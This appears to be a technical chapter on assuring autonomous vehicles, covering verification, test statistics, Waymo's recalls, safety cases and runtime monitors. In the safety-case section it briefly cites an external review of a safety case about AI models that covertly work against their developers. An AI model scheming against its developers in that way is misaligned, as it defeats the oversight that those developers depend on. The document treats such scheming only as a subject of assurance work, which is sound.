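Sifakis noted in 2018 that automated tools still had to work on a model of the whole system because nobody had found a practical way to automate compositional verification. He also criticised the standard engineering process of dividing a system's requirements among its components, then assembling and testing those components. This process assumes that the requirements can be divided, but dividing them is often difficult. For example, "do not block the fire station" isn't a property of any one of the shuttle's components, such as its detector, planner or brakes.

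Sifakis would rather have designers use architectures that guarantee certain properties by construction. In a client-server architecture, for instance, coordination rules can ensure that every transaction either completes or has no effect, however many clients there are. But designers usually need several such properties at once. Suppose one mechanism in the shuttle restarts the detector after a crash, and another guarantees a new result every 0.1 s. A restart that takes two seconds breaks the timing guarantee. Sifakis calls for a theory that would show when two architectures can be combined without interference.

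Later work on contract-based design suggests his verdict was too sweeping. The TaxiNet tool generated its assumptions automatically. Pinto and colleagues went further and wrote contracts for several layers of a system that taxis an aircraft from the gate to the runway. One component chooses a route, another turns it into a trajectory, and a third follows the trajectory using an estimate of the aircraft's position.

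Pinto and colleagues described the system with two sets of contracts. One set, in temporal logic, covered the order of events, such as never reporting a route as complete before receiving one. The other covered the data, such as whether the route connects the gate to the runway. Automated tools could check whether the contracts for the parts implied the contract for the whole. Because the number of intermediate stops varies between routes, they used induction. They showed that the contracts work for a route with no intermediate stops, and that if they work for a given number of stops, they also work for one more.

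However, people had to do most of the work before they could run the tools. Pinto and colleagues found that writing the models was slow and required experts in formal methods. They had no formal way to combine the two sets of contracts, and relied on having designed them not to conflict. They were looking for gaps in the method and did not try to specify a complete system.

Pinto and colleagues also left unexpected obstacles out of their scenario. With obstacles added, the aircraft might have to stop halfway along a trajectory, and every layer above would need that information. They expect that such a change could require a completely new set of models. A campus shuttle meets unexpected obstacles all day, so its engineers would have to include them in their models from the start.

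Another problem is that the neural network satisfies its contract only with some probability. Pinto and colleagues want methods that use this probability to work out how likely the whole system is to meet its requirement. Burgio and colleagues list the same need as their first open challenge. Watson and colleagues have since shown how to do this for small models with known conditions.

On this evidence, tools can check how components fit together, at least in models of modest size, but people still have to choose the components' contracts. AI agents might reduce this work, as they have with other proofs. But a good contract is an abstraction of everything on the other side of an interface, and researchers who used agents to verify the xv6 kernel found them poor at inventing abstractions.

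### Which properties combine

Safety properties, which state that something bad never happens, combine well if every assumption has a matching guarantee. Two components can rely on each other. Suppose the camera delivers a sharp image as long as the shuttle hasn't braked violently, and the planner doesn't brake violently as long as every image so far has been sharp. If the first image is sharp, the planner doesn't brake violently, so the next image is sharp too, and so on.

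This reasoning fails for properties that require something good to happen eventually. The two deadlocked processes in NASA's Remote Agent each waited for a signal that only the other could send. Each could have had a contract to send a signal if it received one, and both would have satisfied that contract even while waiting forever.

Engineers can add up worst-case errors and delays, as Pinto and colleagues do for errors in position. If the shuttle's estimated position is within 0.3 m of its true position, and the controller keeps the estimate within 0.2 m of the path, the shuttle is within 0.5 m of the path. If the detector takes at most 0.1 s, the planner 0.2 s and the brakes 0.2 s, the shuttle reacts within 0.5 s. But if the detector and the planner share a processor, a crowd of pedestrians might slow both down, and the separate measurements would no longer apply. Adding also fails where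 errors amplify each other, as they did in Alice, and engineers then need a bound for the whole loop.

Engineers can also add failure probabilities without assuming independence. If the shuttle is safe whenever all its components work, the probability of a dangerous failure is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities. The engineers could allow the detector 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour and everything else another 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the total would be at most 10⁻⁷ however the failures were related. They need independence, or a separate calculation for each shared cause, only when they multiply probabilities to account for a backup.

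Statistical confidence in a combined claim falls as the number of component results grows. If engineers have 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate of each of ten components, they can count on only 50% confidence that all ten limits hold, because the ten 5% risks of error may add up. To keep 95% overall, they need 99.5% for each component. By the zero-failure formula, each test must then last 5.3 times the average interval between failures they want to claim, instead of 3 times.

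Testing the shuttle in parts can therefore take longer than testing it whole. If the engineers allot half the target failure rate to the detector and half to everything else, they need 97.5% confidence in each part. That takes about 74 million failure-free hours per part, compared with 30 million for the complete vehicle.

Splitting the system into components saves time only for parts that the engineers can prove correct or test faster than they would run in service. They already have a proof of the braking code, and they can put the brakes on a test rig that makes an emergency stop every 10 seconds instead of every 10 hours. Ten rigs could then make as many stops in about three months as the brakes would make in 74 million hours of service. No rig can do this for the detector, because testing it requires real pedestrians who don't know they are part of a test.

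## Repeating the evidence after each software change

All the evidence the shuttle's engineers have collected comes from one release of the software. If they improve the detector or fix a fault in the planner, they have to work out which of the old results still apply to the new release and collect the rest again.

### What a new release does to each kind of evidence

Test hours lose the most value as evidence when the software changes. The zero-failure formula assumes a constant failure rate, and any change to the software can alter that rate. If an assessor counts only the current release's miles, a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week needs about 69 weeks to collect the 275 million death-free miles in the RAND calculation. Few developers would leave their software unchanged for that long. With a new release every eight weeks, each release collects 32 million miles. If nobody dies,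 those miles show only that the death rate is below about nine times the human average.

Miles driven on earlier versions still provide some evidence about the new one, because most of the software usually stays the same. The size of a change is a poor guide to how much evidence they provide, since one changed line in the braking code can affect safety more than a thousand changed lines in the passenger display.

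Simulation is much easier to repeat, since rerunning every scenario takes only computing time. But engineers may have tailored some of the tests to the old release. If they trained simulated traffic to exploit the old planner's weaknesses, that traffic may miss weaknesses in the new one.

A proof about the old code doesn't cover the new code, but a proof assistant can automatically recheck the proof against the new code and report the first step that no longer follows. Suppose the engineers save computing power by having the controller check the distance to a pedestrian 5 times a second instead of 10. The braking rule allows for 0.1v metres of travel between checks, but the shuttle now covers 0.2v, so the old proof fails at the step that used 0.1v. At 10 m/s, the shuttle doesn't brake when the pedestrian is 16.5 m away, and by the next check she is 14.5 m away, which is half a metre too close.

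Changes to the detector from retraining are harder for engineers to interpret than edits to the planner. Comparing two versions of the planner shows which lines of code changed. Retraining may change nearly all of the detector's 25 million weights, and engineers can't infer anything about pedestrian detection from any single difference. Any robustness proofs for the old weights also stop applying. Verification tools can sometimes reuse part of an old proof if the weights have barely changed, for example after rounding to save memory, but retraining usually changes them much more.

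A better average score doesn't rule out new faults. Suppose the old detector missed 100 of 10,000 recorded pedestrians and the new one misses 80. The new detector might catch 60 of the people the old one missed but miss 40 people the old one caught. If most of those 40 people are in wheelchairs, the engineers have made the shuttle more dangerous for wheelchair users while improving its score.

The recordings also become weaker evidence each time the engineers use them to choose a detector. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians has about a 5% chance of completing 300 recorded encounters without a miss. If the engineers train 20 such detectors, and their misses are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one will have no misses. Reporting the clean record of a detector chosen this way would be misleading, so the engineers need fresh recordings for the final test.

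### Choosing what to repeat

Regression testing means rerunning old tests on new software to check that whatever used to work still works. It is justified after every change, and in simulation there is little reason to run only some of the tests. With 10,000 copies running at ten times real speed, the shuttle's 17,000 hours of simulated encounters take about ten minutes. Track tests cost more, so the engineers may want to repeat only the relevant ones. Passing shows that the new release has kept the abilities the tests cover, but it provides little evidence about faults the change introduced elsewhere.

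Engineers use change-impact analysis to decide which tests to repeat. They start from the changed part and follow every connection to other parts that use its output or share its resources. New brake pads change the stopping distance, which affects the braking rule but not the detector. A new detector can affect the planner, the controller and anything that runs on the same processor. The analysis justifies skipping a test only if the engineers know all the connections. When a single neural network handles everything from camera to steering, every part is connected to every other, so they can't skip any tests.

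Engineers can also measure the impact by replaying recorded drives through both releases and noting where their decisions differ. A dangerous failure of the new release happens either where the old release would have done the same thing or where the two differ. So

λ_new ≤ λ_old + r × p,

where λ_new and λ_old are the failure rates, r is how often the releases differ, and p is the chance that the new release's choice is dangerous when they do.

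Suppose the engineers have shown that the old release has at most 9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. The shuttle's target then leaves 10⁻⁸ per hour for dangerous failures introduced by the change. If the two releases behave differently once every 1,000 hours, at most one in 100,000 of these differences may be dangerous. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 situations in which the releases differ, without a dangerous failure. Simulating them at 20 seconds each takes about 1,700 hours. The shuttle would need 300 million hours on the road to encounter that many, so the method saves time only if the simulator is realistic enough to replace road testing.

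The method has other weaknesses. A recorded pedestrian can't react when the new release brakes earlier than the old one did, and the recordings probably won't include a difference that arises once in 10 million hours. If every release also adds 10⁻⁸ to the limit the engineers can defend, that limit doubles after about nine releases, even if none of them made the shuttle any worse. Eventually the engineers need new evidence about the whole vehicle.

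Incremental proof means proving only the parts that a change affects. If the engineers rewrite the planner and prove that it still meets its old contract, the proofs of components that rely on that contract remain valid, as long as its assumptions about the environment haven't changed. If the new planner needs the detector to report people at 20 m instead of 15 m, the engineers also have to revisit the detector. AI agents that write proofs should reduce the work of repairing them, but people still have to notice when the contract needs changing.

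### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recalls show these problems in practice. In a recall, a manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and describes the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and can update them itself, so the remedy is sometimes in place before the company files the report. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as Waymo's sixth.

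| Filed | Vehicles | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 (25E084) | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still signalling them to stop | Software update, completed in November 2025 |
| May 2026 (26E026) | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Restrictions on where and when the cars drive; final remedy in development when Waymo filed |
| June 2026 (26E035) | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software update, completed in June 2026 |
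| November 2026 (26E086) | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; software remedy in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update, completed in November 2026 |

Waymo describes the faults and remedies in these filings, but not the tests the software had passed before release, so any conclusion about those tests is an inference.

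### School buses: an interaction

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the feature had caused no known trouble with stopped school buses until a release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, the software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could then drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out.

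Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September. On 22 September its monitoring detected the first known case, in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued too early. Engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in such events. NHTSA opened its own investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions resulting from the fault.

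Changing the prediction method affected the priority-vehicle feature, which, as far as the filing shows, had itself stayed the same. Waymo's pre-release tests probably either didn't include a school-bus encounter that triggered the fault or included one whose result nobody noticed. If engineers had chosen regression tests only for the code that changed, they could easily have left out the priority-vehicle feature. To catch the fault, a change-impact analysis would have had to check every feature that used the predictions.

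Ordinary driving exposed this fault slowly. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, so it covered roughly 18 million miles between mid-September and the end of the update. It received one citation per 1.5 million miles. A 100,000-mile road test would have had only about a 6% chance of including an event that led to a citation, although cars must also have passed buses without being caught. A simulated bus stop could have exposed the fault on the first run if the simulated bus gave the prediction software the same cues as a real one.

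### School buses: did the fix work?

Waymo installed the fix after what it calls successful validation, but its cars continued to pass school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is reviewing whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, in a recall query it opened in November 2026. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing.

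The cause of a later incident may be unrelated to the original fault. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator, describes one such incident from January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

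In that case the software may have given the bus the right priority, as the fix intended, and then acted on a wrong answer from a remote assistant. These findings are preliminary. If they hold, testing the software alone would not have prevented the incident, because the remote assistants are also part of the system. Even if the fix had removed the fault it was written for, it would not have been enough to protect a child crossing the road.

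Waymo replied to the query that its cars had received no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. In autumn 2025 they had received about one every four days for the original fault. By the zero-failure formula, showing a tenfold reduction takes about 125 days of school term on the road without a citation, counting weekends in both periods. The months since March are probably enough, even after subtracting the summer holidays. But this record covers whichever releases the cars ran after March, so it provides little evidence about the November 2025 update. Police also don't see every violation.

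### Flooded roads: a wrong priority

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept driving.

Perception therefore worked, and the detector would have passed a test on its own. The filing doesn't explain why the car continued, but the software most likely gave too much priority to keeping moving. Waymo may have had a reason for this, since stopping on a fast road risks a rear-end collision. Its pre-release tests either didn't include water this deep on a road this fast, or allowed a pass for slowing down.

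The recall covers systems dating back to March 2022, and as far as the filing shows, no recent release caused this fault. The behaviour could therefore have survived many rounds of regression testing. Repeating the original tests after every release won't expose a fault if they lack the scenario that triggers it.

Waymo responded the same day by narrowing the operating domain. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was much quicker than writing and validating new driving behaviour, but it depends on predicting where the water will be.

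### Freeway construction: wrong priorities and unrecognised situations

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways in November 2025. On two days in April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' detection of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

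In Phoenix, the cars didn't recognise the signs. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars in the Bay Area may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Engineers can test recognition by varying the signs and cones. To test priorities, they have to add a second hazard, such as a stopped truck, that makes the closed lane look like the safer choice. Waymo probably hadn't run enough variants of one or both kinds of test.

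To address both causes, Waymo improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone. It began the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June, four days before the last car had the new software.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the next filing that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing freeway traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

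California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing repeated entries into construction zones despite Waymo's corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). To return, Waymo has to prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo also suspended freeway driving elsewhere. It had allowed its cars on freeways in five areas, including Phoenix and Miami (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

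The June remedy evidently didn't keep cars out of closed lanes, which makes it the clearest example of an ineffective fix, though it may have made entries rarer. Nobody outside Waymo can tell without the number of freeway miles driven before and after the update. The new entries may also have involved kinds of closure that the update didn't address.

The timing of the failures also makes it harder to calculate a failure rate. Twelve of the 13 entries in spring happened on two days. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next one that arrives. The zero-failure formula assumes that failures are independent, and these were not. An analyst would do better to treat them as three bad days than as 13 separate failures.

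On that count, there was one bad day about every 13 days between 11 April and 18 May. To show with 95% confidence that a fix had made bad days ten times rarer, Waymo would have needed more than a year of freeway driving without one. The real figure is somewhat lower, because the company had restricted freeway driving for part of the period. Still, the nine days between starting an update and resuming service were far too few for a statistical check on the road. Waymo must have relied on simulation, track tests and engineering judgement to justify resuming.

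The second November recall followed the collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo completed the update on 6 November, about two weeks before filing the recall. The gap was probably an unrecognised situation, in which an instruction still applied after the person giving it was out of sight.

### Few crashes, unforeseen faults

Waymo reports that the same fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. When the company announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The recalls are consistent with these figures. They involved faults that nobody had foreseen before release, in situations that make up a tiny part of the driving, and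 most of the incidents ended without a collision.

A good overall crash rate doesn't make the faults harmless. Waymo reported no collisions in the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. At 95% confidence, even if the incidents were independent, that record would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per incident. A car that enters a work zone once in a million miles barely affects the fleet's crash statistics, but the danger to road workers is a good reason to take it off the freeway.

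### New cities and new kinds of road

Evidence can also become invalid when the software stays the same but is used somewhere new. If the university opens a second shuttle route past a hospital, the detector will encounter people on crutches and in wheelchairs far more often. Its old miss rate doesn't carry over because it was an average over a different mix of people, though the proof of the braking code still holds if the new road is as flat as the old one and has as much grip.

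Regression tests are a weak check on a software change that alters the operating domain, because they were designed for the old domain. Engineers have to repeat the hazard analysis first and then add test scenarios for whatever is new.

Waymo's freeway service shows how hard this is even with long preparation. Its cars had driven on California freeways for years before the public launch, according to Paoletto, and the company expands in stages, from closed courses to phased testing on public roads. Within about six months of the launch, it had restricted freeway driving twice. Testing may have missed the problem with closed lanes because specialists in the test cars took over before it arose, or because a small test fleet encountered fewer unusual closures.

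Several changes can also happen at once. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing the school-bus fix and opened its freeway service, and the DMV approved a larger operating domain in Northern California. If incidents increase after a month like that, analysts have to separate the effects of the software from those of the new roads.

A fleet starts with few miles in a new domain. If freeways account for 2% of a fleet's 4 million weekly miles, it covers 80,000 freeway miles a week and would need 66 years to collect 275 million. Even the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed for a claim about injuries would take 49 weeks, and the software would have changed several times by then.

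Waymo planned to reach more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, including London and Tokyo, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. Traffic in both cities drives on the left, so oncoming vehicles pass on the car's right and pedestrians stepping off the nearest kerb approach from its left, the reverse of Phoenix. Waymo will have to repeat its tests of turns, overtaking and crossings for this layout. Mirroring the American scenarios won't reproduce London's road signs or the way people in Tokyo cross the street.

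## Making the release decision and dividing the work with runtime protection

Somebody has to decide whether the evidence is good enough before the shuttle carries its first passenger, and again before every new release. *Runtime Certification?* (Rushby, 2008) describes certification as a judgement that deploying a particular system in a particular context won't pose unacceptable risks. Traditionally, a standard prescribes the evidence that developers must produce, and nobody explains how it shows that the system is safe. This works well in fields that change slowly, where long experience shows that the prescribed evidence is enough. Nobody has such experience with driverless shuttles, so the assessor needs a safety case, which sets out the claim, the evidence and the argument connecting them.

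### Building the safety case

The main claim might be that release 1.0 of the shuttle has at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour on its campus loop, in daylight and without snow or ice. For road vehicles, safety means the absence of unreasonable risk. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that the argument must therefore address the risk that remains.

The engineers break the main claim into smaller ones until they can support each directly with evidence. They have allotted half of the target to pedestrians, so for the start of term they might argue that:

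- people step into the shuttle's path at most once an hour;
- the detector reports them while they are more than 15 m away, in all but one in 20 million encounters;
- the shuttle stops within 15 m of a report.

Rushby suggests writing such an argument as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

This means that if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true, the design S meets the requirement R. Once the assumptions are written down, the assessor can ask what supports each one, what would happen if it were false, and whether the shuttle can check it while driving.

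A defeater is a reason a claim might be false. Low sun, for example, is a defeater for the claim about the detector. The engineers have to resolve it with new evidence or a redesign, or record it as a remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about the reasoning, the evidence and the context. For the shuttle, these could be that the engineers multiplied the probabilities of events that aren't independent, that they made all their recordings in July, and that the university might open a nursery beside the loop.

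| Evidence | What it supports | What it assumes | What would reveal a false assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the braking code | The shuttle stops within 15 m of a report | Reaction within 0.5 s and braking at 5 m/s² | A logged stop longer than 15 m |
| Brake tests on a rig | The brakes rarely fail | Wear on the rig matches wear on the street | Inspections that find faster wear |
| 999 recorded encounters | The detector reports 99% of people at 18 m or more | Future pedestrians and light resemble the recorded ones | Late reports in clearly more than 1% of new encounters |
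| Simulated scenarios | An estimated collision rate | Situations occur as often as in the model | Driving logs with a different mix of situations |
| Failure-free test hours | A limit on the overall failure rate | The software and the conditions stay the same | A change log showing a new release or route |

The detector has the weakest evidence, since the recordings can't support a claim better than a miss rate of about 1%. A better braking proof can't make up for this.

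*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is about AI models that covertly work against their developers, but its advice applies here too. Nobody can accept the remaining risk while a safety case has defeaters that the developer hasn't dealt with. The shuttle's maker therefore has to collect more evidence, narrow the operating domain or add runtime protection.

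### Signs of a weak case

Unstated assumptions are hard to spot because the assessor has to notice that something is missing. It helps to look for results stated without conditions, such as a stopping distance with no mention of road surface, passenger numbers or tyre age.

Assessors should also be suspicious of very small probabilities. Nobody has observed a detector in 10¹⁵ encounters, so anyone who claims a miss rate of 10⁻¹⁵ must have multiplied larger probabilities together. The assessor should ask for evidence that the failures are independent. The shuttle's engineers don't have that evidence.

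Developers may also mistakenly present test coverage as a measure of safety. The shuttle's 50 pairwise tests cover every pair of parameter values, but coverage would still be 100% if the shuttle failed half of them. Aviation has a milder version of this problem. Developers of critical aircraft software must meet a demanding code-coverage criterion called MC/DC, but Rushby finds it unclear whether meeting it is evidence of thorough testing, good requirements or the absence of unintended functions.

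It is also a bad sign if a developer can't say which part of the case is weakest. According to the external review, Google DeepMind's case didn't analyse how critical each claim was or how much confidence it needed. The reviewers recommend asking developers which parts they think are weakest, ideally after forming an independent view.

Some cases depend on work that nobody has done yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes an example case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. It argues only that RobotCorp could make a safety case once it had implemented certain controls and gathered the evidence. This is reasonable for its stated purpose of deciding whether to fund more work, but anyone who used it to approve a release would be relying on controls that didn't exist.

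### Handing control to simpler software

Runtime assurance can reduce how much engineers have to prove about complex software. In a common arrangement called Simplex, the complex software drives most of the time. A monitor hands control to a simple, verified controller if the vehicle is about to leave a safe set of states.

A state is in the safe set if the simple controller could take over there and keep the vehicle out of danger from then on. It isn't enough that the vehicle hasn't crashed yet. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no controller can stop it in time. The shuttle is in the safe set if the clear path ahead, c, is at least its stopping distance at speed v:

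c ≥ 0.5v + v²/10.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle leaves this set. In the SOTER framework of Desai and colleagues, the monitor runs once every Δ seconds. It switches to the simple controller if

Reach(s, any, 2Δ) ⊄ safe set.

Here s is the current state, and Reach(s, any, 2Δ) is the set of states the vehicle could reach within 2Δ seconds, whatever commands the complex software gives. The monitor looks two intervals ahead because the next check is one interval away, and the simple controller may need another interval to act. Suppose the shuttle's monitor checks every 0.1 s and a separate limiter caps the speed at 10 m/s. At that speed, the shuttle can travel 2 m in two intervals and then needs another 15 m to stop, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller once there is less than 17 m of clear path.

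The monitor returns control when the vehicle is back in a region from which no commands could take it out of the safe set within 2Δ. For the safety proof to apply, the engineers have to show that the region meets this condition, that the simple controller never lets the vehicle leave the safe set, and that the monitor and both controllers run at least once every Δ seconds. The only other thing they need to know about the complex software is the range of commands it can give.

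This helps with frequent releases. If the engineers rewrite the shuttle's planner, the proof about the monitor and the simple controller still holds as long as the new planner can't give commands outside that range. The proof also doesn't get harder as the planner grows more complex.

### What happened to SOTER's drones

Desai and colleagues measured how much this protection slows a drone. The drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a circuit of four points under a fast controller that could steer it into obstacles, and 24 seconds under the safe controller alone. With the fast controller in charge and the safe one ready to take over, it took 14 seconds.

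They then simulated 104 hours of flight, about 1,505 km, between randomly chosen points. A safe controller took over and prevented a potential failure 109 times. The complex software was in charge more than 96% of the time, so the protection rarely interfered. But the drone crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the monitor had switched control, but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough for the drone to recover.

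These crashes are consistent with the proof, which assumes that every controller runs on schedule, but an assessor who had read only the proof would have expected none. The researchers used ordinary operating-system timers, which don't guarantee that controllers run on schedule. They believe a real-time operating system, which is designed to meet such deadlines, would prevent the crashes, but they left that for future work.

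### A monitor for the blinded detector

At the start of term, low sun that blinds the shuttle's detector causes 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a monitor checks for glare, for example by counting overexposed pixels, and catches 99% of these cases. If the fallback always works, the rate falls to 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is still ten times the target. The monitor would have to catch 99.9% of cases to reach the target of 10⁻⁷, and even then glare would leave no allowance for failures from other causes.

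A second monitor that also counted overexposed pixels would add little, because it would probably miss the same cases.

The monitor still makes the target much easier to demonstrate. If it misses at most one dangerous situation in 1,000, the software it protects can cause up to 10⁻⁴ such situations per hour and the shuttle will still meet the target. Showing each of these limits with 97.5% confidence gives 95% confidence overall. That takes about 37,000 hours of driving without a dangerous situation and 3,700 glare tests without a miss, instead of 30 million hours for the whole shuttle. Software right at the 10⁻⁴ limit would probably fail the driving test, so its actual rate needs to be somewhat lower.

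The saving is possible because engineers can create glare on purpose. Glare coincides with a pedestrian about once in 10,000 hours, so waiting for 3,700 such encounters would take 37 million hours. But the monitor only has to detect glare, so engineers can test the monitor on an empty road by driving into the evening sun or shining lamps at the camera.

However, this argument multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the monitor's miss rate holds in the dangerous situations the software actually gets into. The assessor should check that it does. For example, testing the monitor in glare provides no evidence about whether it will catch the detector overlooking a person lying in the road in perfect light.

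### A slower fallback

When the monitor detects glare, the fallback could slow the shuttle to 3 m/s. This reduces its stopping distance to 2.4 m, or 3 m on wet leaves. The blinded camera still can't detect anyone at that distance, so the fallback needs its own sensor. An ultrasonic sensor that detects any solid object within 4 m would be enough, and the engineers wouldn't have to define what counts as a pedestrian. At full speed, the sensor would need a range of at least 15 m, and the shuttle would keep stopping for lamp posts near bends.

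The switch also takes time. Slowing from 10 to 3 m/s takes 1.9 seconds, including the reaction time, and the shuttle covers 14 m while it slows. If the last good image showed 30 m of clear path, the shuttle reaches the 17 m limit 1.3 seconds after that image, so the monitor has to detect the glare before then. Even that deadline is optimistic, because somebody could walk onto the path after the last good image. Desai and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their obstacles stood still.

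### What still has to be verified before release

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* asks, "who checks the checker?" Sifakis and Harel point out that even if engineers treat the complex software as a black box, they have to build the trusted parts from models and validate them properly. The shuttle's trusted parts include the glare monitor, the ultrasonic sensor, the code that slows the vehicle and the mechanism that switches control.

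The monitor can fail by missing glare or by raising a false alarm. If it checks 10 times a second and one check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the shuttle will brake suddenly about 3.6 times an hour. The braking could injure a standing passenger, and the operator might turn the monitor off. One F-16 pilot said that a single false intervention by the aircraft's automatic ground-collision avoidance system would probably make pilots switch it off.

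That system also shows runtime assurance working well. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A simple fallback suits ground avoidance because the ground doesn't move, the aircraft carries a map of it, and the same manoeuvre works almost every time. It suits a campus shuttle less well, because the shuttle has to avoid people, who move and don't appear on any map.

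A monitor also has to work when the main system fails. If the shuttle's monitor relied on the detector's list of pedestrians, it would miss any pedestrian the detector missed. Rushby describes a similar problem on an Airbus A340 in 2005. Two engines ran out of fuel and stopped, although other tanks held plenty. The computer that moved fuel between tanks was generating the right commands but couldn't send them, and the backup systems didn't take over because the two fuel computers hadn't reported that both had failed.

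### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is often a safe fallback for a shuttle on a quiet campus road, but a poor one on a railway crossing or in a fast lane with traffic close behind. Even on campus, a stopped shuttle could block the fire station exit. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, but it can circle safely until its fuel runs low.

A protective action can itself cause danger. In 1997, the pilots of an Airbus A300 were recovering from a serious loss of control, and the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The designers of its software had assumed that such a high reading must be an error, so the software performed a reset, which blanked the flight displays when the pilots most needed them.

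Two safety limits can also conflict. A drone may have to leave its permitted airspace to avoid hitting the ground, so the designers have to decide in advance which limit takes priority. If every available action is dangerous, a monitor can't help, so the designers have to keep the vehicle out of such situations, for example by not letting it onto a railway crossing unless there is room for it on the far side.

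Runtime assurance is unnecessary if a simple controller can do the whole job or if engineers can fully verify the main controller. It adds cost and components that can fail. A slow shuttle in a fenced lane might be better off with the simple controller alone.

### Releasing in stages

If some faults will appear only in service, the maker can limit the harm by deploying only a few vehicles at first. Suppose the shuttle has a dangerous fault that occurs once every 1,000 hours, and the maker needs a week after the first failure to take all the shuttles out of service. A hundred shuttles running nine hours a day would have, on average, about six more dangerous failures in that week. Two shuttles would have an average of 0.13.

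However, staged release can't show that the shuttle meets its target. If the maker runs two shuttles for a total of 1,000 hours and then ten for a total of 10,000, without a dangerous failure, the combined record supports a limit of only about one dangerous failure in 3,700 hours, which is about 2,700 times the target rate. If the maker changes the software between the stages, the record supports even less.

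Makers should decide before launch what would make them stop the service, because once it is popular, it's easy to find a separate explanation for each incident and continue. They can also learn from events short of a crash. If the shuttle's monitor keeps intervening at one bend, the engineers can investigate before anyone gets hurt.

### Keeping the safety case current

A safety case can become outdated when the software or the campus changes. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) recommends developing the safety argument together with the system from the earliest stages and maintaining it while the system is in service. Developers often maintain it by hand, which is expensive and leads to mistakes.

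Abeywickrama and colleagues have automated part of the work for their nuclear inspection robot. The engineers keep a list of questions about a probabilistic model of the robot, such as how likely it is to enter a forbidden zone. Whenever they save the list, a plugin runs a model checker and uses the results to rebuild the corresponding part of the safety argument, with one subclaim for each question. This keeps old results out of the argument.

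The plugin can't detect whether the model still matches the robot. If somebody changes the motor software but nobody updates the model, the plugin will produce the same argument as before. The engineers also have to link results from a second verification tool by hand.

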